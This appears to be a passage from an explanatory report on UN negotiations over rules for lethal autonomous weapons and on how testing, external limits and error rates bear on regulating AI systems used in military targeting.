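The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. They finished early on 21 November, having agreed that experts would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts can also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. Every decision requires consensus among the 128 parties, so any one of them could block a protocol.

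Supporters of a treaty wanted much more. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention, and 130 that supported some kind of binding instrument. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that the ICRC described as calling for negotiations on an instrument.

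Russia led the opposition. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States. But according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the American delegation looked for a consensus. The United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

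Other states' positions are less clear. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also describes European and NATO states, China and Iran as supporting or being open to a new protocol.

France and Germany were also among the 42 states that said in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That statement left open whether the result should be binding, so France and Germany may not have changed their position.

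Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Some campaigners now want to pursue a treaty outside the convention. States could move to the General Assembly, where decisions do not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not block a treaty by either route, but they could decline to join it.

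The new mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Unless the experts widen it, System B will remain outside whatever they produce.

### Limits, tests and the cost of delay

Part of the disagreement is about engineering. The case for special rules is weak where a limit outside the model prevents the harm. System C, for example, cannot fire a weapon because it is not connected to one. The case is much stronger where avoiding harm depends on the model's judgement, because other software could not confirm that a building is the right target without repeating the model's analysis. Defenders of existing law could point out that nothing outside System A confirms that its target is a tank either, but testers have measured how often System A gets this wrong.

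People also disagree about what tests can show. Graduated review works only if testers can establish an error rate for each approved use and that rate remains a fair guide after the next update. A record of error rates for one use over several versions of a model would help to settle this, but none seems to be public. If independent teams found that the rates stayed within a few percentage points for two years and compared well with those of analysts working unaided, a prohibition on that use would be hard to defend. If the rates changed sharply with every new model, even a demanding reviewer would always be assessing a system that was about to be replaced.

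Delaying rules and delaying the use of good systems can both do harm. In den Bosch warned in March that technology would overtake states if they waited. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, eight versions will enter service during the experts' two years. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months and rejected an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. Five versions would enter service in those 15 months. But a rule that kept a good assistant away from targeting staff could lead to the deaths of civilians whom the assistant would have noticed.

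Wrongly restricting a system is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. A government that restricts a system on its own authority can lift the restriction when better evidence arrives. A force that has relied on System B for three years may have retrained or dismissed the analysts who used to read the reports, and it cannot get them back quickly. This favours restricting a use first and relaxing the limits later, preferably with a fixed date for reviewing the evidence.

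Rivals would find it hard to verify a shared prohibition, because a state could load a language model into a munition overnight without changing how the munition looks. This difficulty supports Boulanin's doubts about a pause among the major powers. It is a much weaker objection to strict national reviews, because a commander benefits from knowing what a weapon will do whether or not the enemy has tested its own weapons.
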